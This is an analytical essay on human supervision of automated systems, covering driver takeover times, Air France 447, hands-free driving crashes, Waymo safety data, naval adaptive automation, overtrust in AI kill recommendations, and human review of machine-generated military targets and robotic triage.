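Drivers can regain physical control well before they understand the traffic. In Gold's experiment, drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but generally handled the situation worse. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (Banks, Shaw and Large) cites research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. A car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time.

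The same review cites recommendations for seven or eight seconds' warning. That would give most of the distracted drivers in the table enough time to act, but not to check a mirror first. It might be enough to brake in an empty lane, but not to change lanes in heavy traffic. When drivers could take over at their own pace, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

All these figures apply only when something prompts the driver. In many partly automated cars, the driver is expected to notice hazards that the car has missed, so there is no alert from which to time the response.

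### Why operators respond late or wrongly

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch automation failures. Volunteers completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it.

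The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either 87.5 or about 56 percent, and alternated between those levels every ten minutes for others. When reliability was constant, people caught about 33 percent of the faults the automation missed, compared with about 82 percent when it alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Another group, who only had to watch the gauges, caught failures very efficiently. This suggests that the people who missed failures could have seen them, but had turned their attention to other work because the automation seemed predictable. A driver with a navigation screen is in a similar position, with even less reason to check because real failures are rarer.

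Automation can reduce drivers' situation awareness by making them inattentive, but it does not always do so. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites experiments in which automated driving improved awareness because motivated drivers used their spare attention to watch the road. Whether this happens outside the laboratory depends on what else drivers want to do. According to the US accident investigators discussed below, numerous studies have found that drivers are more likely to do other things when the car is partly automated than when they drive manually.

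Operators can also be wrong about the machine's current mode, meaning which functions are active and how they will behave. They may then do something that would be correct in another mode. This is more likely when a machine has many modes or switches between them by itself, as adaptive automation does.

The evidence that unused skills fade is weaker than commonly thought. In a 1958 laboratory experiment reviewed by de Winter and colleagues, people who had learned to keep a model plane level returned to the task after one or two years. They performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. This suggests that long-term memory for the skill holds up well, but a pilot in an emergency does not have 15 minutes to practise. Other research found that people forget procedures more readily than continuous control skills.

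In a 2016 simulator study, long-haul pilots flew less accurately by hand than short-haul pilots, perhaps because they make fewer landings. But the two groups also flew different types of aircraft. A proper test would keep some operators from practising for a long time, and few would agree to that. In a 2014 simulator study of airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments.

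### Air France 447

Having time to respond was not enough to save Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting.

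The same fault put the flight controls in a mode without Airbus's usual protection against stalling, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

The pilot took the controls within seconds, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. But the crew never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

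The French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The warnings were also misleading, so lost skill alone is not to blame. The stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The pilots also had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

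More hand-flying in ordinary conditions might not have prepared the crew for this failure. They needed practice at recognising it and a display that made that easier.

### Crashes under hands-free driving

Some cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but the drivers must still watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes in early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

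In San Antonio, Texas, a driver using BlueCruise was following directions to a charging station when he hit a stopped Honda at about 120 km/h, killing its driver. In the five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for no more than one second in total. BlueCruise's camera system alerts drivers who look away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count, so the system classed him as attentive until the crash.

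Twice earlier in the trip, the car asked the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds. It also alerted him to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The second alert came when he was roughly 270 metres from the Honda, but he soon went back to looking at the screen.

The Philadelphia crash killed two people. The driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position in a similar car, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Alcohol and speed could have caused this crash without any automation, so it is weaker evidence against hands-free driving than the San Antonio crash.

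The cars were also poorly equipped to help. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden needless braking is dangerous. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking based on radar and cameras to react reliably in such conditions. The design therefore relied on drivers to respond to stopped vehicles at these speeds, but the owner's manual did not explain the cruise control's limit.

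The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford's system detect repeated short distractions and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone, and that regulators require similar monitoring in all new cars of this kind. Ford replied, in a statement to CNN carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This does not contradict the criticism, because a system can work as designed and still be unsafe for inattentive drivers.

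The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating openpilot, comma.ai's software that adds automated driving to existing cars. It opened the case in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). More than 30,000 vehicles use the system, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. NHTSA has not yet established that the software caused the crashes.

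These cases show how supervision fails, but not how often. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. US rules don't require cars to record whether such a system was on, so the NTSB believes the national database misses many crashes. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate whether hands-free driving is safer than driving by hand.

### Keeping the operator ready

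Better attention monitoring would fix some of the faults in these cars. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires top-rated cars to warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at once or for ten seconds in any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. By NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that followed this rule would have warned him. But he had already received two alerts. A warning under this rule might have come earlier, but he might have looked back at the road for only a moment.

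In the few experiments that compared warning types directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 experiments, also associates alerts with shorter take-over times. Ford's warnings escalate from a message and a chime to continuous sound and vibration, and then the car brakes. A driver who looks up briefly resets the sequence, so it protects only drivers who stop responding altogether.

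Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested periodic manual work in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as before. Participants did three half-hour sessions with automated engine monitoring. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes. Participants in a second, adaptive group took over only if they had been missing too many failures. Control groups left the automation on throughout.

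Everyone was poor at catching failures at first. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had worked by hand caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was back on. This is good evidence that a short manual period can restore attention. It does not show how long the benefit lasts over months of work, or whether people would catch a failure that happens once in a career. Timing also matters, because handing back control in heavy traffic could cause an accident.

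In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration applied a similar idea to pilots' manual flying skills, asking airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. An airline can choose a quiet day for this and have a second pilot monitor the flight, whereas ordinary drivers have no training department or colleague to help them.

Shared control, as when a car adds force to the driver's steering, avoids the handback by keeping the driver involved all the time. David Abbink argues in the debate with de Winter and Petermeijer that this constant involvement helps drivers catch errors. An earlier review by de Winter and a colleague found that shared control improved performance only slightly over manual driving.

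The three eventually agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and alternating control in simple ones. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but few experiments have compared the two directly. People also can't rest under shared control, which removes much of what they want from automation.

If the driver does not respond, the car can slow down or stop by itself. BlueCruise slows to about 6 miles per hour if it can still detect the lane markings and no vehicle is ahead, and stops completely if it cannot detect them. Slowing or stopping is better than continuing at speed with an unconscious driver, but it may leave the car in a motorway lane. The people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia were in vehicles that had stopped in a lane.

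### Driving without a standby human

A more radical answer is to build a car that never needs a person to take over within seconds. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can give a car guidance, but the car must remain safe while it waits. This approach also avoids relying on a test driver to watch a machine that rarely fails. Having a test driver did not prevent an Uber test car from killing a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

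Waymo's latest safety analysis covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). By the company's count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*), which implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030.

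An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

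These studies are strong evidence that a car can have a low crash rate without a standby driver. They compared driverless cars with ordinary human driving, not with supervised automation. The human drivers also included drunk and exhausted people, so the driverless cars' advantage would be smaller against an alert driver in a modern car.

A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. One also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

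Waymo said nobody was hurt, but paused freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to use city streets.

A standby driver might have recognised the patrol car's purpose, but could also have been looking at a phone. Without a standby driver, the company and the regulator have to decide in advance where the machine is good enough to drive. An advantage of this approach is that the freeway ban removed one kind of road without ending the whole service. Its weakness is that somebody has to discover the dangerous conditions first, and here they were discovered while the cars were driving on public roads.

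### Where a machine can stop

A machine does not need a standby operator if it can always reach a safe state by itself. For a vehicle, this usually means stopping. Stopping must be safer than continuing, and after a fault the vehicle must still be able to steer and brake for long enough to reach a suitable place.

| Situation | Is stopping safe? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow city street | Usually | Blocking traffic or an ambulance |
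| Motorway with a free hard shoulder | Often | The car must change lanes safely first |
| Motorway lane | Only as a last resort | Fast traffic from behind |
| Tram or train on a signalled line | Usually | Fire, tunnels and stranded passengers |
| Airliner in flight | No | It must keep flying until it lands |

Many vehicles may also stop at once for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests piled up, and some cars blocked junctions. A whole fleet waiting for help can obstruct a city's emergency services.

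An aircraft can't pull over and stop the way a car can on a hard shoulder. Garmin Autoland is the closest equivalent, but it needs working sensors, controls and engines for the rest of the flight, and a runway within reach. A small drone may be able to land in a field. An air traffic controller can't stop the aircraft already in a sector either, and can only keep new ones out.

An aircraft can sometimes hold a stable path while the crew diagnoses a fault. When airspeed readings fail during cruise, pilots can keep flying safely by setting a known nose angle and engine thrust. An autopilot could hold the same settings as long as it still received measurements of the aircraft's angle to the horizon. On Flight 447, the instruments that measured that angle were still working.

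## Does human approval prevent wrongful killing?

Requiring a person to approve each shot protects people only if the approver would refuse a wrong target, and in experiments many people give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees with them. Approval also seems to avoid the problem of the late takeover only when the weapon can wait for an answer, which isn't always possible in combat. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, which is one reason navies have studied adaptive automation.

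### Adaptive automation on a warship

Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, worked with colleagues on an adaptive system for a naval command centre. Their paper *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* starts from the "track", the ship's record of one aircraft, vessel or missile. For each track, the crew has to combine the sensor readings, classify the type of craft, identify it as friendly, neutral or hostile, assess the threat, keep watching how it behaves and, if necessary, engage it with weapons.

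Work can move to the machine task by task and track by track. An overloaded officer might keep the unknown aircraft and leave the machine to identify airliners flying in their usual lanes. Officer and machine both assess every track all the time, and the system stores their answers separately. It can then work at four levels:

| Level | What the machine does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
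| Advice | Keeps its opinion ready to look up | Decides and acts |
| Consent | Also signals when its opinion differs from the officer's | Decides and acts |
| Veto | Acts and alerts the officer | Can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely | Nothing |

One set of triggers is meant to detect overload. The system counts all tracks, those that are unknown, suspect or hostile, and those on which officer and machine disagree. It also times the officer's responses to its signals. In an earlier paper, *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) worked out a threshold for one officer. He took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge a signal, so with a 3-second margin, the system would offer more help when he took longer than 35.9 seconds. But he received only 21 signals in one whole scenario, too few to rely on response times alone. The designers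 left out body sensors because earlier research had found them difficult to use in command centres.

Another set of triggers acts as a backup for single tracks. If nobody has engaged a hostile missile by the time it reaches a certain distance, or a track is still unidentified when it crosses a set range, the machine steps in even if the officer is not overloaded. It does so because the officer may have been distracted or be putting off a decision with serious consequences.

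*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes "working agreements" in which users set the lowest and highest permitted levels of automation in advance. The design has no fixed list of tasks reserved for the officer, but a navy could let the machine identify tracks by itself while always requiring an officer's consent to engage. The agreement keeps the machine within the authority it was given, but a navy can still grant too much. If it allows engagement at the veto level, the machine can fire unless an officer objects.

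*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. Adaptive automation improved efficiency by 60 percent overall and by 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no harmful side effects. But a test with eight people is too small to reveal rare mistakes, and higher efficiency does not show that officers would be right about whom to shoot.

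A finding from runs without adaptive help is more relevant to approval. Eight Dutch warfare officers and assistants completed simulated patrols, some of which involved smugglers who might have been terrorists. The smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks, and participants responded more slowly and left more signals waiting, but they did not report a higher workload. De Greef and Arciszewski think participants kept the work comfortable by concentrating on the area near the ship and accepting the risk of not identifying other tracks. One participant said he should have given the highest workload rating much of the time because he hadn't finished the work. An officer who feels in control may therefore have left many tracks unchecked.

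### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine can change such a decision. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials they saw eight greyscale aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then came back without its symbol, and the trial continued as follows:

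1. The participant said whether the image had shown enemies or civilians.
2. A robot agreed or disagreed at random.
3. The participant could keep or change the identification.
4. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The researchers reminded all participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and nobody learned during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

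| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants were usually right at first, so a robot that disagreed with them was usually wrong. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was worthless too. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text.

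Their behaviour was understandable. The symbol had gone, so looking at the image again could not help them, and they had only a vague memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The experiments are good evidence that human approval fails as a safeguard when people have nothing to check the robot's advice against. They are much weaker evidence about analysts who can study the imagery again, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model real military procedures.

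The participants were also more willing to change their minds after first seeing enemies than after first seeing civilians. This reluctance to kill offers some protection, but the robot still changed most decisions.

### Do trained people resist bad advice?

In a larger experiment, the evidence stayed on the screen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance was highest, at 25 percent, among people with a moderate background in AI and lowest, at 16 percent, among those with the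 most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their curve measures how much people relied on the advice, some of which was correct. Relying on it was also fairly reasonable, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the question. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets also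 gave more weight to an adviser that had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the civilians.

Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, when AI was less familiar. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but selection for the academy or greater motivation could still explain some of it. The cadets were also identifying drawings of aircraft, without the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer.

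Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they treat as a sign of aversion to algorithms. This figure is doubtful because it probably includes many people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the easy trials with AI advice, or roughly 260 for the cadets. Their count is 516, close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524).

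### The Patriot shootdowns and USS Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for this class were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the battery still lacked some of its communications equipment, so the Patriot crew could not easily ask anyone else. They had about a minute to decide. The investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

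On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet after its software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers fired the missiles while the people in charge believed they could still decide whether to fire.

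Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to errors in the automation and partly to an organisation that habitually relied on automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that there had been thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks.

Crew members misreported correct data on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a military code and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and expectation had probably led them to distort the data.

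| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's information | A missile attacking the radar (wrong) | An aircraft climbing with a civilian code (right) |
| Crew's belief | The same as the machine's | An Iranian fighter was attacking |
| Time to decide | About a minute | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain |
| Other evidence | The flight path, if the crew waited | A nearby US frigate, whose captain thought the aircraft was no threat |

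Kahn and colleagues oversimplify the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. Aegis supplied correct measurements, but people had to work out what they meant. The display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Some later analysts think the false report came from this.

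The captain who approved the Vincennes attack had legal authority, asked for confirmation and waited before firing, but everything he knew came through people who had already misread the situation. A second approval from someone in the same room might not have helped. An alert that compared the crew's belief with the radar data, as the Dutch consent level does, might have. The same alert would have been useless to the crew that fired on the Tornado, because the machine's identification was wrong and they had no other information to check it against. Neither always trusting the machine nor always trusting the person would have prevented both disasters.

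### How long can an officer look at each case?

The number of approvals expected per hour limits how carefully anyone can check. De Greef and Arciszewski cite a rule of thumb that work should occupy people for no more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. At 75 percent, an officer has 2,700 seconds of working time in an hour:

time per case = 2,700 seconds ÷ cases per hour

Suppose that it takes 15 seconds just to open a case and read the recommendation.

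| Cases per hour | Time per case | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes | 8 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 135 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 180 | 15 seconds | None |

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and one officer can complete nine an hour. Sixty cases an hour would need seven officers, or fourteen if two people had to check each case separately. If a faster machine produced more cases, officers would have less time for each check unless the commander added reviewers or let cases wait.

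Officers could spend less time on easy cases. With 60 cases an hour, they could give 50 of them 20 seconds each and the other ten 170 seconds each. But someone has to sort the cases first. If the machine sorts them by its own confidence, officers will spend the least time on the cases where it is confident but wrong. The Tornado could have been one of these, since it met the software's criteria for a missile.

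### Reviewing machine-generated targets in recent wars

Accounts differ on how long reviewers spent checking targets in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to this testimony, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

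The Israeli military responded that it does not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, judge that the account of decisions made in seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

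These accounts are partly compatible, because busy reviewers may skip an independent examination that the rules require. Neither the testimony of six witnesses nor a statement of the rules can show how often that happened. Records of how long reviewers spent, what they opened and how often they refused approval would be much better evidence, but Israel has not published them.

If the testimony is accurate, the check was also too narrow. Confirming that a target is male catches a mistake only when the person is a woman or girl. It would not reveal that a man had the same name as a militant or had recently acquired a militant's phone.

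The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to combine data and find possible targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026, in which 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. For the same number of targets, that is about 1 percent of the staff time per target. Scrutiny of each target may have fallen less than that, because many of the 2,000 probably collected and passed on information rather than judging it.

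Bloomberg reported that US Central Command relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Official US policy calls for human judgement over the use of force. Neither the report nor the policy documents how commanders checked targets or how many they turned down. Faster delivery could improve the checks if commanders used the time saved to look for civilians.

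### What makes an approval informative

An approval is evidence that a target is right only if reviewers approve wrong targets less often than right ones. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 95 percent of the right ones. The first reviewer also approves 90 percent of the wrong ones, while the second approves only 20 percent.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
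|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| First reviewer | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| Second reviewer | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

The first reviewer turned down 55 targets, which might look conscientious in a report, but removed only ten of the 100 mistakes.

The second reviewer most needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own reasoning. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but giving them patient information that the AI lacked did. A targeting officer could likewise learn more from a new video of the building than from a higher confidence score. As with paired sensors, a second reviewer adds little if both people rely on the same faulty track.

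The evidence should also cover the people who might die. In *Design for responsibility*, De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) propose a partnership between operator and machine that protects the operator's moral perception. For example, before a strike on a house, the screen could show the people seen entering the house as prominently as the target's name.

Time matters only if reviewers can use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have learned more by waiting, but they believed a missile was coming at them. Refusing or waiting is much less risky when the target is a person asleep at home than when it may be about to hit a ship. An approval rule that works for planned strikes may therefore fail in missile defence. Whether a machine may then fire without approval is a separate question.

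Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. An officer who must justify refusals but not approvals, or whose commander expects a certain number of targets a day, has an incentive to approve. A fair rule would let an officer stop a strike by refusing it or asking for more evidence, without being penalized, and would send disputed cases to someone who is not judged by the number of strikes. The weapon must also be unable to fire until the approval arrives, whereas the launchers that killed the Hornet's pilot could fire before then.

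Feedback is the hardest condition to meet in war. Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot was guessing, and a real reviewer may not learn who a strike killed. Investigations of past strikes help, but they come late and miss many errors.

Airport security has a partial solution. Software adds images of fake weapons to some X-ray scans, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A military could similarly plant false targets among real ones, either in exercises or with a lock that prevents any launch. If reviewers approved 18 of 20 false targets, their commander would know that the approvals were nearly worthless before one caused a death.

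## Which life-and-death decisions may be delegated to a machine?

Planting false targets would show a commander whether officers catch a machine's mistakes, but not whether an accurate machine should be allowed to choose on its own whom to kill. People already accept some life-and-death decisions that machines make without human approval. Hardly anyone objects, for example, when Auto GCAS pulls up an F-16 whose pilot has passed out. Anyone who argues against letting machines kill therefore has to identify a difference between killing and rescue.

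### Four kinds of decision

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Have those at risk agreed? | Time available | Is the goal clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averting a danger to the operator | Usually, because the operator gets control back | Often, through training or purchase | Seconds or less | Yes, to keep the operator alive |
| Choosing between harms to others | No | Passengers perhaps, bystanders no | Less than a second on the road, years at the design stage | Partly |
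| Ranking casualties for rescue | Yes, until the delay costs a life | No, though most would want faster help | Minutes | Partly |
| Selecting people to kill | No | No | Seconds in defence, hours or days for a planned strike | No, because the law requires judgement in each case |

The decision to avert a danger to the operator is the easiest to delegate, because the person at risk is also the one who benefits. The need for speed is the weakest reason to delegate in the case of planned strikes, where an officer may have a day to examine a target. A ship's crew under missile attack, by contrast, can argue that only a machine is fast enough.

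Choosing between harms to others is harder than rescuing the operator. Suppose a car cannot stop in time and will hit one of two people. Its software has a fraction of a second to select an action, using a rule that its designers had years to think about. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government accepted software designed to reduce the number of injuries, but rejected any choice of victims by age, sex or health. It also said that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A 2021 German law forbids autonomous cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

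Public opinion doesn't fully match these rules. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas online, and respondents tended to spare the young over the old. But a majority's preference is a poor substitute for the consent of the older person who would be hit. The dilemmas are also artificial, since a car can rarely tell ages reliably and braking is usually the best option. Designers more often have to decide how to distribute small risks, for example how close a car may pass to a cyclist to stay further from an oncoming lorry.

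### Ranking casualties from a distance

Researchers are developing robots to do part of the triage before a medic arrives. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a battlefield system in which a drone searches for casualties, wearable sensors measure their vital signs, and software classifies each injury as low, mild or severe. Soldiers can put the sensors on beforehand, but *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) notes that this is often unrealistic in a civilian disaster, so robots there have to rely on cameras and other remote sensors.

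*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a team of flying and ground robots built for a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots find victims in mock disasters and estimate their vital signs, alertness and injuries. Competitors send these assessments to DARPA for scoring, so a mistake lowers their score but doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

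The measurements are still unreliable. Longo cites an experiment in which a drone estimated heart rate with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and got no usable result in a third of recordings. Movement, lighting, blood, dirt, skin tone and anything blocking the view affected performance. Some triage protocols treat a pulse above 120 as a sign of urgent need, and an error of that size could make a pulse of 128 read as 114. Systems that try to detect consciousness have trouble with slight movements and clothes that move in the wind.

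Most of these tests used healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples. Real casualties are more likely to be bleeding, writhing or covered in dust, so the system may fail most often on the people who most need help. If it also works less well on dark skin, people with dark skin will wait longer than others with the same injuries. An average accuracy figure can hide both problems, so Longo wants evaluators to count missed people, unusable readings and cases where the system reverses the order of priority.

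Designers also have to choose what happens when a reading fails. Ranking the person last could be fatal, while ranking everyone without a reading first could send medics to people who are barely hurt. Using an estimate is worse if the screen presents it as a measurement. It is more honest to label the person "unknown" and include an instruction to send someone to look. The Aerial Remote Triage System, a drone protocol that Longo describes, similarly gives people who appear to be dead a violet label, because its designers did not think a drone could ethically pronounce death.

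That protocol checks for major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life, and gives casualties instructions through a one-way loudspeaker. Someone who is deaf or doesn't understand the language might therefore appear less responsive than they are.

The ranking omits people the sensors don't detect, who may be indoors, under rubble or out of range. A list of 40 casualties can look complete when another 15 are inside a collapsed building, and Longo warns that being visible to the system could come to mean being eligible for rescue. A map of the places the drones have not searched would help, but only if the commander kept some responders free to go there.

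Even with accurate sensors, people would have to decide whether to maximise survivors or treat the most urgent case first. Suppose a medic has one hour. One casualty needs all of it, and treatment would raise their chance of survival from zero to 30 percent. Three others need 20 minutes each, and treatment would raise each one's chance from 70 to 90 percent. Software can calculate that treating the most badly injured person saves 0.3 lives on average, while treating the other three saves 0.6.

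A triage drone that misreads a third of casualties may still be much better than having no information for two hours, particularly where responders can't safely go. There is therefore a strong case for using drones to find people and advise medics, but only a weak one for letting them withhold help. Longo also cites experiments in which people stayed more engaged and followed ethical rules more closely when they took advice from a machine or delegated particular tasks to it than when it performed triage autonomously. The EU's AI Act classifies civilian emergency triage systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

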